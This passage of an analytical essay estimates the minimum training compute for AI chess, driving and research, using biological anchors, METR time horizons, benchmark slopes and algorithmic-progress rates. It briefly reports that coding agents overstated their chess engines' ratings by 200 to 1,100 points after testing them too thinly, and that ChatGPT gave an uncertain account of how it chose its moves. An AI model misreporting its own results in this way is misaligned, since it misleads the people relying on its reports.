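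This result shows that such a network is enough to imitate the neuron, but a smaller one might be too. The brain may also not need everything its neurons do. Carlsmith uses a computer chip, Nvidia's V100, to illustrate the risk of overestimating. The chip has 2 × 10¹⁰ transistors and runs at about 10⁹ clock ticks a second. Someone who didn't understand it might count one FLOP per transistor per tick and estimate that it performs 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. It actually performs about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, so the estimate would be 200,000 times too high.

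The brain's chemistry may also do something useful with little energy that a digital computer can reproduce only in many steps. Landauer's limit would not rule this out, because it applies to the brain's own operations and not to the compute needed to imitate them. But if the brain itself performed 10²¹ FLOP/s, it would be within a factor of seven of the limit even if each operation erased only one bit. That is hard to reconcile with spikes that each give off billions of times more heat than the minimum for erasing a bit. The high estimates are more plausible as estimates of the compute needed to copy a brain in detail, which a research system doesn't have to do.

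### From running speed to training compute

Forecasters who agree on the speed of the brain can still disagree widely about training compute, because people learn from much less data than neural networks do. At 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, a brain uses about 6 × 10²² FLOP in its first 20 years, a fifth of what GPT-3's training took. On this view, as Byrnes notes, producing a 20-year-old engineer takes only about 20 times the compute of a year's work by that engineer. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, has suggested that for AI models the ratio of training compute to the compute for a year's work might be several hundred million. Byrnes has no good explanation for the difference.

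Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, gave most weight to the assumption that AI would go on learning much as neural networks did in 2020. TAI stands for transformative AI, and her target was a model whose copies would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. This is a different test from expert research, though a model that could do most research would probably come close to passing it. For this case her formula is

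training FLOP = F × H × D

F is the number of operations the model performs in a "subjective second", the time it takes to process as much as a person does in one second. H is the "effective horizon", the number of subjective seconds it takes to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse. D is the number of effective horizons that training requires, and it grows with the number of parameters.

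Cotra set F at about 10¹⁶, ten times her central estimate for the brain, to allow for cruder designs. She then used existing networks to estimate the number of parameters. They typically perform 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter in each pass, and she expected a transformative model to need 0.1 to 10 passes a second, which gives a range of 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per parameter per second. She used about 30, which implies 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, about 600 times as many as Beam has in total.

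If training takes one stretch of experience per parameter and each stretch lasts 30 seconds, the total is 10¹⁶ × 30 × 3 × 10¹⁴, or about 10³² FLOP. If each stretch lasts a thousand times longer, the total rises to about 10³⁵ FLOP.

The horizon was Cotra's biggest source of uncertainty. A model that predicts the next word gets feedback almost at once. For a customer service call, the horizon is at most a few minutes. A researcher may need months or years to find out whether an approach was good, but training on shorter tasks might teach many of the same skills. She thought every value from one second to several years was plausible.

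### Six anchors and a date

Cotra divided this case into three by horizon and added three other comparisons with biology. She called all six "biological anchors". The table gives each anchor's median and the weight she put on it, from a summary by Epoch AI.

| Anchor | What it assumes | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Training takes what a brain uses from birth to age 32, after adjustment | 10²⁸ | 5% |
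| Short horizon | Feedback takes 1 second to 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes, with feedback over years | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Feedback takes 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | Feedback takes 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | Training takes what all nervous systems have used since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

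The remaining 10 per cent was for the possibility that all the anchors are far too low.

The lifetime anchor shows how much these figures depend on judgement. A brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for 32 years would perform about 10²⁴ FLOP. The anchor's median is 10,000 times higher, partly because the things people build are usually less efficient than their counterparts in nature. A low figure would also have implied that some systems trained before 2020 had a good chance of being transformative, and none of them were.

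For the evolution anchor, Cotra assumed that about 10²¹ animals were alive at any time and that the average one had the brainpower of a nematode, a tiny worm. The anchor's total of 10⁴¹ FLOP, spread over some 600 million years, is about 5,000 FLOP/s per animal. A well-known later account, Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, gives the total as 10⁴⁵ FLOP, 10,000 times too high.

Cotra then estimated when a developer could afford the required computation. She assumed that better methods would halve the requirement every two to three years and that the price of computation would halve about every two and a half years. She also assumed that spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025, up to 1 per cent of the GDP of the largest economy. Her median date for transformative AI was 2052, with about an 8 per cent chance before 2030 and 78 per cent before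 2100.

### How the forecast looks in 2026

The growth rates in this forecast can now be checked against six years of data. In 2023 Tom Davidson published a version that also allowed for AI speeding up its own development, which moved the median from the early 2050s to 2043. In 2025 John Crox compared both forecasts with measured growth, and Astral Codex Ten, a blog that had covered the original report, discussed his results in 2026. The table shows the annual growth factors. The assumed growth in actual compute was calculated from the other two assumed figures.

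| | Assumed | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Actual compute of the largest training runs | 2.8 | 3.6 |
| Algorithmic progress | 1.3 | 3.0 |
| **Effective compute** | **3.6** | **10.7** |

The figure 3.6 appears twice by coincidence. Effective compute is the product of the two rows above it. On a logarithmic scale, about three-quarters of the error came from algorithmic progress. The measured factor of 3.0 is close to the factor of 2.7 a year implied by the 8.4-month halving time for language models.

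Cotra said she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model. Her main source was a study of AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. It found that by 2019, newer networks could match AlexNet with 44 times less training compute, a halving about every 16 months, or a factor of 1.7 a year. She then assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers couldn't work directly towards a goal that nobody had reached. Both the AlexNet estimate and the downward adjustment turned out to be too pessimistic. According to Astral Codex Ten, later research found that efficiency improves much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones like AlexNet's.

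The medium-horizon median of 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP is 10¹¹ times GPT-3's 3 × 10²³ FLOP. Starting from GPT-3's level in 2020, effective compute would reach the median in 2040 if it grew 3.6-fold a year, and in 2031 if it grew 10.7-fold. Crox put the measured rates into Davidson's full model and got a date of 2030.

The forecast was also too confident. It gave less than a 10 per cent chance to dates as early as those many forecasters now consider most likely. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, pointed out in 2022 that the model was overconfident because it used single values for the fall in prices and for algorithmic progress instead of ranges.

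### Two critics of the method

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the risks of AI, rejected the anchors altogether. He expected a new approach to make the calculation irrelevant. Nobody could build an aeroplane in 1900 and many people could by 1920, but assuming a steady yearly gain in efficiency would not have predicted the change. He also argued that if existing methods would take until the 2050s, researchers would probably find better ones first.

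Astral Codex Ten replies that no such break has happened. The biggest change since 2020 is that models now reason at length before they answer, which the blog considers too small to count as a new approach. Yudkowsky's conclusion that AI would arrive before 2050 has held up better than his reason for it, since existing methods improved faster than Cotra expected. But his objection to the anchors still applies to a minimum-compute forecast, because neither the brain nor evolution rules out a different method that needs far less compute.

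The blogger nostalgebraist argued that the whole model depended on Moore's law, the long-running fall in the price of computation. If that continues, there will eventually be enough compute for almost any requirement, even rerunning evolution. Astral Codex Ten replied that every forecast has background assumptions, and that given this one, the model is still useful because it calculates when the compute will be available. But nostalgebraist also complained that Cotra had based her assumption about algorithmic progress on very little research, and that assumption turned out to matter most.

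### What a date can't test

The record since 2020 lets us check forecasts of how fast effective compute grows, but not estimates of how much a transformative model requires. Crox's rerun corrected the growth rates but kept Davidson's approach to the requirement, so its date of 2030 depends on a number that nobody has checked. Many forecasters now expect similar dates, but their agreement doesn't show that the dates are right.

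Even a correct date would be weak evidence about the compute requirement. If effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year, a 1,000-fold error in the requirement moves the date by less than three years. Astral Codex Ten reports that removing all the anchors except the most plausible one barely changes the forecast. This is reassuring about the date, but it does not show that the estimate of minimum compute is accurate.

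Astral Codex Ten also argues that AI's progress on longer tasks has ruled out the shortest horizons, because models can already do most tasks that take a person seconds, and many that take hours, without being transformative. But Cotra's horizon measures how long feedback takes during training, not the length of the tasks a model can complete. A model that learned mostly by predicting the next word can finish a task that takes a person several hours. This suggests that training with quick feedback can produce longer-term skills, which would lower the compute requirement.

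Testing the anchors directly requires a system that can do research. Suppose a model trained in 2026 with 10²⁷ FLOP does research at expert level. If algorithmic progress reduced the compute needed by a factor of 3.0 a year, the reduction over six years would be about 700-fold, so training the model with 2020 methods would have taken roughly 7 × 10²⁹ FLOP. That is less than the median of every anchor except the lifetime one. The conversion assumes that better methods help with research as much as with the tasks used to measure algorithmic progress. If the model failed at research, the anchors would gain little support, because a failure can't establish a lower bound on the compute required.

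## Estimating research ability from existing models

AI systems now do part of what researchers do, so a forecaster can estimate the minimum compute for research from existing models instead of from the brain. If a model already passes the test for research, its training compute is an upper bound on that minimum. If none does, the forecaster can plot the scores of weaker models against their training compute and extend the line to the passing score. Both estimates depend on the choice of test.

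### What counts as doing research

"Research ability" can mean proving an open theorem, finishing a machine-learning project or running a research programme for months. AI can already prove open theorems. Besides the proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an AI system proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open question about how much faster quantum computers can be, in November 2026. The Quantum Insider reported that month that the system, built by the startup Physical Superintelligence and using a non-public Anthropic model, found the proof on the third day of a run. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) mentions the proof alongside other recent AI results, including a proof about the equations of fluid flow and draft patches for nearly a thousand security flaws in Linux.

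An AI trying to prove a theorem only has to succeed once. Gregory Lewis points out in *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* (2026) that any success rate above zero at making scientific breakthroughs would be transformative. Mathematicians also fail at most of the famous problems they try. But someone who gives an AI a routine project wants it to succeed nearly every time.

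For machine-learning projects, the best-known measure comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR times human experts on a set of tasks, has a model try the same tasks, and fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the time people needed. The model's "50 per cent time horizon" is the task length at which the curve gives it a 50 per cent chance of success. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* stresses that the horizon measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long the model works on them. On tasks near GPT-5's horizon, the model always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

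| Model | Released | 50 per cent time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about a working week |

The first four figures come from Timothy B. Lee (2026), who notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks, so few remaining tasks could show the limit of its ability. The human times were also uncertain, because in January METR (2026) had measured them for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the others. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, using a new set that includes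 much longer tasks. On that set, the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, according to Faisal (2026) in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, which is also the source for the GPT-6 Astra figure.

### Benchmark tasks and real projects

METR's tasks are self-contained and mostly have answers that a program can check. Work inside a laboratory is messier, and the models do worse at it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's coding agents complete research tasks on their own. Between March and October, their success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours.

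These figures allow a rough estimate of a time horizon for real research work. METR's type of curve is a straight line if the vertical axis shows ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the success rate, and the horizontal axis shows the logarithm of task length. Placing each group of tasks at the middle of its range on that scale gives these horizons:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent success | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
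| 80 per cent success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

Each line is fitted to only two points, and the 80 per cent readings lie far below the shortest tasks in the data. But Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, also gets 16 minutes for OpenAI, after allowing for ambiguous or impossible tasks, and about 9 minutes for Google. On METR's tasks, Claude Mythos Preview already had an 80 per cent horizon of 4 hours in early 2026. Part of that gap arises because the people METR timed were skilled but new to each problem. A specialist who knows the project might be up to ten times faster, so a task that METR rates at four hours could take 24 minutes by OpenAI's measure.

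The forecast therefore depends heavily on the success rate required. Progress over those seven months would look rapid at a required rate of 50 per cent, but there would be hardly any at 80 per cent.

METR has also tested research engineering on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level as quickly as possible. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR gave six models up to $10,000 per run to improve on a record from March 2026. GPT-5.5 cut the training time by about 1 per cent and Claude Opus 4.8 by about 1.5 per cent, while the apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were noise. METR estimates that human contributors spend about $2,500 of working time on each 1 per cent cut. The best model was cheaper than people only up to a budget of about $3,300. These models are older than GPT-6 Astra, so the result is a poor guide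 to what the newest models can do.

Epoch AI tried newer models on its own work. None of the six it tested met the standard it sets for employees, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

Running a programme for months also requires deciding what is worth doing, and the models appear to be worse at this. For its November update, METR asked them to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. OpenAI said in September that it had built an "automated research intern", which carries out well-defined tasks under direction, and it aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.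 Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) notes that OpenAI's agents still rarely did high-level planning.

A system can fairly be said to do "research at or above expert level" if, given several months and an ordinary budget for experiments, it produces work that specialists rate at least as highly as a good professional's without knowing who did it. No system has been shown to do this across a whole field. Some come close in pure mathematics, because a proof checker can verify much of the work and experiments cost almost nothing.

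### The training compute of models that pass

For mathematics, then, the lowest training compute among the models that pass should be an upper bound. But we can't tell which model used the least, because the developers of the strongest models don't publish their training compute. The table combines figures that anyone can calculate from published parameter and token counts with Epoch AI's estimates for two models whose developers disclosed less.

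| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 2 × 10²⁵ | Epoch AI's estimate |
| Llama 3.1 405B, open | 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 405 billion parameters, 15.6 trillion tokens |
| DeepSeek-V3, open | 2024 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 37 billion active parameters, 14.8 trillion tokens |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | Epoch AI's estimate |
| Beam, pre-training only | 2026 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 23.4 billion active parameters, 23.8 trillion tokens |
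| GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2, Gemini 4 | 2026 | undisclosed | |

Growth rates help to fill the last row. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the largest training runs have grown about fourfold a year over the past decade. Starting from GPT-4 in March 2023, that gives about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP for the largest runs of late 2026, and starting from Grok 4 in July 2025 gives nearly the same. The agreement is mildly reassuring, but neither calculation measures the particular models that produced the November proofs, which may have been smaller or larger. A few times 10²⁷ FLOP is a reasonable guess at an upper bound for proving open theorems.

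The smaller models in the table might also pass with better software around them or more attempts. Nobody has a strong reason to spend months testing whether a two-year-old open model could prove a famous conjecture, so the true minimum compute for mathematics may already be well below the guess.

### Compute that the figure leaves out

The headline figure for a model's training compute can omit reinforcement learning, as Beam's does, or, for a distilled model, the compute used to train the model it was distilled from. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* excludes distilled models when it relates compute to ability, because their own training compute explains only part of their ability.

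Inference adds little to the compute used for training. The median OpenAI researcher's daily use of agents in October would have cost $2,400 at list prices. If the average price is $5 per million tokens and the model has 100 billion active parameters, that is 480 million tokens a day, or about 10²⁰ FLOP. A thousand such researchers working for a year would use about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, less than 1 per cent of a 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP training run. However, the assumed price and model size could each be wrong by a factor of several, and a long search for a single proof could use far more than one researcher's share.

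Experiments can take much more compute than either. Mathematics research needs almost no compute for experiments, but a system that studies how to train language models has to train some. A thousand trial runs the size of Beam's pre-training would take 3.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, as much as the research system itself may have taken. OpenAI asked its researchers what share of their team's compute they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 30 per cent. They value the agents highly, but not enough to give up most of the compute for their experiments. A forecast of the minimum compute for "research" therefore has to specify the field or explicitly exclude experiments.

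### Why error is predictable and scores are not

If no model passes, the forecaster has to extrapolate. Training loss, the average error in predicting the next token, usually falls along a smooth curve as compute grows, like the curve Waymo's researchers fitted for driving. The curve is smooth partly because loss averages over a vast number of predictions, so luck on any one of them has little effect.

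A task score is less forgiving. Suppose an answer has 30 steps, all of which must be right, and the model gets each step right with the same probability:

| Chance of getting one step right | Chance of getting all 30 right |
|---|---|
| 90% | 4% |
| 95% | 21% |
| 98% | 55% |
| 99% | 74% |

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that steady progress on single steps can look like a sudden leap in the final score. Many abilities that seemed to appear abruptly in larger models improved gradually when the scoring gave partial credit.

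Partial credit doesn't solve the forecaster's problem, because the forecaster needs to predict whether a model will pass. Schaeffer and colleagues returned to the question for multiple-choice tests in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024). A model gets a multiple-choice question right if it gives the correct option a higher probability than every other option. Loss reflects the probability of the correct text but indicates little about how the model spreads the remaining probability over the wrong options, so two models with the same loss can have different scores.

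Newer evidence shows the same difficulty on a larger scale. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the loss (also called log-perplexity) of the company's models on a sample of its own code. Lower loss is better. GPT-3.5, at about 0.99, could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4, at about 0.91, could make good use of step-by-step reasoning. A model at about 0.76 began to solve open problems in mathematics that OpenAI had been posing to its models for more than a year.

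If the logarithm is natural, the typical probability that the model gave the correct next token rose from 40 per cent at a loss of 0.91 to 47 per cent at 0.76. That increase gives no indication that the ability to prove important theorems appears between those two losses. Pachocki writes that it wasn't clear beforehand which abilities would appear at which loss, and *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by thezvi, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's comment that nobody on Earth had predicted it. Pachocki expects further major abilities at 0.68 to 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be. In 2025, a perfect forecast of the loss curve would not have been enough to work out how much compute a research system needs.

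Loss also fails to capture much of what makes a model useful. According to thezvi, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have nearly the same loss despite being released almost three years apart. Yet METR's time horizon was 4 minutes for GPT-4 and about 6 hours for GPT-5.2, roughly 90 times longer. Most of that gain came from post-training and from letting models reason before they answer, neither of which has to lower the loss on ordinary text.

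Even the loss curve can bend when plotted against time. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's data, one falling by 0.022 a year until early 2026 and the other by 0.156 a year since. Extending the earlier line from GPT-4's level in late 2025 would have predicted a loss of 0.76 after almost seven years, but OpenAI reached it in less than one. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the bend is partly an artefact of the measurement. The sample of code is also small, but the results in mathematics are hard to explain if nothing changed.

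### How the slope moves the threshold

To turn scores into a compute estimate, a forecaster needs a scale on which models of very different strength can be compared. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* builds one from 1,324 results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. It gives each model m a capability C and each benchmark b a difficulty D and a steepness α, and chooses the values that best fit

score = σ(α × (C − D))

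where σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. If a model's capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, the predicted score is 50 per cent. A model that has never taken a hard benchmark can still be placed on the scale through the easier ones it shares with other models. GPT-4 comes out at 1.60, GPT-4.5 at 2.09 and GPT-5 at 2.65.

Within a family of models trained by the same recipe, capability rises by a fixed amount each time training compute F is multiplied by a fixed factor:

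C = k × ln F + b

The slope k is the return on extra compute, and b stands for the quality of the methods. Raising capability by ΔC with the same methods requires e^(ΔC / k) times the compute.

As an example, take a time horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, as the bar for research. The Rosetta Stone paper finds that METR's horizon in minutes is roughly e^(3.69 × C − 4.58). For GPT-5 this gives about 3 hours, in line with METR's figure. A month corresponds to C = 3.74, which is 1.09 above GPT-5. Three families of Meta's Llama models supply the slopes:

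| Source of the slope | k | Compute needed, as a multiple of GPT-5's |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 230 |
| First Llama models | 0.18 | 420 |
| Average of the three families | 0.168 | 650 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 8,600 |

The estimates differ by a factor of 37, even though all the slopes come from one company's models and each slope fits the data it was estimated from. If training GPT-5 took 10²⁶ FLOP, the requirement could be from 2 × 10²⁸ to 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

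The error grows with the distance of the extrapolation. If one slope implies that the threshold is 10,000 times today's compute, a slope one-fifth lower implies 100,000 times, because 10^(4 / 0.8) is 10⁵. An error of one-fifth in the slope would not be unusual with only four models in each family.

The choice of benchmark also matters. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, by Jaeho Lee, shows that Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which uses the same approach with a different scale, gave the model 170 for mathematics but 164 for software engineering. Naam reports a rule of thumb that five points correspond to a doubling of METR's 80 per cent horizon, so the two scores suggest noticeably different levels of research ability. Lewis makes a more basic objection: benchmark scores may rank models correctly without measuring how far apart they are. If so, a straight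 line fitted to the scores is meaningless. The close fit with METR's horizons, which explains 85 per cent of their variation, partly answers this objection, but METR's horizons are also based on benchmark tasks.

Extrapolations of this kind have recently underestimated progress. A forecast based on data up to April 2026 predicted that, without writing out their reasoning, models would be able to do seven-minute tasks by 2028 and half-hour tasks by the end of the decade. GPT-6 Astra can probably already do tasks of 15 to 40 minutes this way, according to *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*.

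The formula also shows that compute alone can't explain such a rapid rise. At the average slope, going from GPT-5's horizon to a 40-hour week takes about 65 times as much compute. The largest training runs grew only about 4.5-fold in the 13 months between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI may have increased its own compute faster than that, and METR changed its tasks in between, but better methods very probably account for much of the difference.

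### Measuring algorithmic progress

Newer models usually have both better methods and more compute, so it is hard to tell how much of their improvement is algorithmic progress.

The Rosetta Stone paper separates the two causes in two steps. Within a Llama family the methods stay the same, so differences in capability reveal k. With k known, subtracting k × ln F from any model's capability leaves b, the part due to methods. Among the most capable models of their time, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore fell by a factor of

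e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

each year. The slope is again the weak point:

| Source of the slope | Annual fall in required compute | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| First Llama models | 5-fold | 2 to 10 |
| Llama 2 | 4-fold | 1 to 10 |
| Llama 3.1 | 20-fold | 7 to 50 |

A low slope means extra compute improves performance only slightly, so the calculation attributes more of the observed improvement to methods. The paper describes the Llama 3.1 figure as suspicious but reports no good reason to discard it. It also tracks the models with the highest b at each date instead of the most capable ones. By that measure, the requirement fell about 9-fold a year (range 3 to 40). This is arguably the better figure for a minimum-compute forecast, since the minimum depends on the best methods available, whether or not anyone has used them in a very large model.

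An earlier paper, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024), found a lower rate. Across language models released between 2012 and 2023, the compute needed to reach a given prediction error halved about every eight months, which is a little under a threefold reduction a year. The Rosetta Stone paper uses benchmark scores instead of prediction error. Methods that help a model use what it knows, such as training it to reason, raise benchmark scores more than they lower prediction error, so both rates could be right.

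The NanoGPT speedrun offers a cleaner measurement because the target and the hardware stay fixed. Since May 2024, 82 improvements have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to less than two, a factor of 33 in roughly two years, or almost sixfold a year. The gain in FLOP is smaller, because some changes save time by keeping the chips busier without reducing the number of operations.

### When the gain depends on scale

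All these rates assume that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in small and large models. Gundlach and colleagues tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They began with an estimate, based on Ho and colleagues' work, that methods became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They then removed the main innovations of that period from small models one at a time, which explained less than a factor of 10 of the gain. They attributed less than another factor of 10 to other known innovations.

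Most of the missing gain came from replacing the LSTM, an older type of network, with the transformer. The transformer's loss falls faster as compute grows, so its advantage increases from modest in small models to very large in big ones. Including this effect, Gundlach and colleagues could explain a gain of about 7,000 times.

A single annual rate can therefore make a minimum-compute forecast too high or too low. Savings measured on small models may understate what the same methods save at 10²⁷ FLOP. Starting from a model at 10²⁷ FLOP and dividing by six for each year of expected progress may overstate the savings, because the later steps apply a rate from large models to smaller ones, where the gains may be weaker. The Rosetta Stone paper acknowledges that the requirement might fall faster at 10²⁵ FLOP than at 10²¹, but had too little data to check.

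### How quickly the requirement falls

If the requirement falls by a factor g each year, a tenfold fall takes

log 10 / log g

years. At threefold a year, this is 1 / 0.477, or about 2.1 years. The table starts from the guess of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP for proving open theorems and applies the three central rates.

| Annual fall | Time for a tenfold fall | Requirement after five years (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
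| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 1.2 × 10²⁵ |
| 6-fold | 1.3 years | 3.9 × 10²³ |
| 9-fold | 1.0 years | 5.1 × 10²² |

After five years, the estimates span more than two orders of magnitude. The lowest is less than a fifth of GPT-3's training compute, which is hard to believe for a system that proves open theorems. This suggests that extrapolating the fastest rate over five years is unreliable.

Algorithmic progress may be speeding up now that AI helps to improve AI. The most detailed outside study is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), that AI development there was very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of help from AI. If algorithmic progress also became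 twice as fast, the annual factor would be squared, from threefold to ninefold, and a tenfold fall in the compute needed would take half as long.

Outsiders can't check the conclusion properly, since Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whose analysis Naam cites, find that higher spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration. Pachocki likewise attributes OpenAI's faster progress in 2026 mainly to long-term research and investment in compute, and less to automation. An apparent acceleration can also be due to chance. The Rosetta Stone paper tested its method for detecting acceleration on simulated data that contained none, and the method wrongly detected one 38 per cent of the time.

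The rates also come almost entirely from tasks with checkable answers, which are the easiest to train on. Applying them to theorem-proving gives an estimate that 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP could be enough by some time between late 2027 and early 2029. No one has measured a rate for research programmes that depend on choosing good questions, and no model has yet succeeded at one, so there is no compute figure to start from.

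## Combining the three estimates for a single system

Superhuman chess takes little compute, safe city driving runs on a computer that fits in a car, and research takes by far the most. The total for a system that does all three depends partly on what counts as one system.

### Three rules for "one system"

The strict rule allows only a single neural network, trained as a whole and working without other programs. The tool rule also allows the network to write programs or call existing ones. The bundle rule allows separate specialist programs and a part that chooses which to run. Some robots are already bundles. According to Epoch AI, the robot maker Figure has connected its robots to OpenAI's models for tasks such as deciding where an object belongs, while other software controls the robots' movements.

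The strict rule has to include the words "trained as a whole". Without them, a developer could put three separate networks in one file, set every connection between them to zero and present the result as one set of weights.

Under the tool rule, a system that can do research needs almost no extra compute for chess. Acher and Jézéquel (2026), in *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?*, asked coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI to write chess engines, without giving them any chess knowledge. The agents produced 34 engines in 17 programming languages, including one for typesetting documents. In mainstream languages, an engine typically cost between $2 and $30. At $5 per million tokens and 100 billion active parameters, $30 pays for 6 million tokens, or about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. That is less than a billionth of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, the rough guess for training a system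 that proves open theorems.

The strongest of these engines reached only about 2100 Elo, far from superhuman. The agents also overestimated their engines' ratings, usually by 200 to 1,100 points, because they tested them in too few games and at too fast a pace. *Sable 1.6* (Hogarth, 2026) describes a much stronger engine, built by a person working with an AI. It is rated about 3200, more than 300 points above Magnus Carlsen's record of 2882 if the engine and human scales match. Claude wrote the code, and Hogarth chose the approach and ran the training and tests on home hardware in about a week. Even an RTX 4090 running at full speed all week would perform only 5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. A system that does expert-level research should be able to do both Hogarth's part and Claude's.

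The tool rule still has to specify which programs the system may use. A few of Acher and Jézéquel's agents called an existing chess library instead of writing an engine. If the system may download Stockfish, a forecaster has to decide whether to count the years of testing behind it, just as with the parent of a distilled model.

It can also be hard to tell which rule a system is following. *ChatGPT is about FIDE 1600* describes games between ChatGPT and Stockfish at increasing levels of difficulty. When asked afterwards how it had chosen its moves, ChatGPT answered that it had written a Python program to play. If that was true, the rating measured the program's play and not the network's.

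Driving requires more resources under the tool rule. A research system could write the training code for a driving network, but it would also need recordings of real traffic, and a shortage of data limited Cruise's models.

### Limits on the combined minimum

Let C₁, C₂ and C₃ be the least training compute with which any system can pass the tests for chess, driving and research. Let C be the least for a system that passes all three, and r the cost of a part that chooses between programs. Under the bundle rule,

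max(C₁, C₂, C₃) ≤ C ≤ C₁ + C₂ + C₃ + r

The left side holds because a system that passes all three tests also passes the chess test, so it can't have used less compute than C₁. The same goes for driving and research. The right side holds because one system could combine the specialist that takes the least compute to build for each task with a part that chooses between them. That system would pass all three tests, so the minimum can't be higher than the total compute used to build it.

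Choosing which of the three skills to use is easy, because a chess position, a street and a research question look nothing alike. A network with 10 million parameters, trained on a billion tokens, would probably be more than enough, and training it would take 6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP.

The sum of the three minima is at most three times the largest, so if r is negligible, even perfect sharing between the skills can't reduce the total by more than a factor of three. That is small compared with the uncertainty about research, where the choice of slope alone changed the estimate by a factor of 37.

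The right side is more useful in practice. Nobody knows C₁, C₂ or C₃, and the available figures are mostly upper bounds. Adding three upper bounds gives a valid upper bound for the bundle, but taking the largest of them does not give a valid lower bound. Putting a number on the left side would require a proved lower bound for at least one ability.

The table shows the sum of the three estimates, using AlphaZero's 10²² FLOP for chess and 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP for research, with open theorems as the test of research ability. The figure for driving is unknown, so the table gives the sum for several possible values.

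| Assumed compute for driving (FLOP) | Sum of all three (FLOP) | Excess over research alone |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10²⁰, the largest model in Waymo's planning study | 3.00001 × 10²⁷ | 0.0003% |
| 10²⁴ | 3.001 × 10²⁷ | 0.03% |
| 10²⁶ | 3.1 × 10²⁷ | 3% |
| 3 × 10²⁷ | 6 × 10²⁷ | 100% |

The estimate for the combined system is the estimate for research, unless driving takes nearly as much training compute. This could change if the requirement for research falls faster than the others. If the research requirement fell sixfold each year, it would be 3.9 × 10²³ FLOP after five years. Driving would then need the most compute if it still took 10²⁴ FLOP.

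### Parameters and compute per decision

The same reasoning works for other measures, though the upper limit is not always a sum, because a bundle stores all its specialists but runs only one at a time.

| Measure | Lower limit | Upper limit for a bundle |
|---|---|---|
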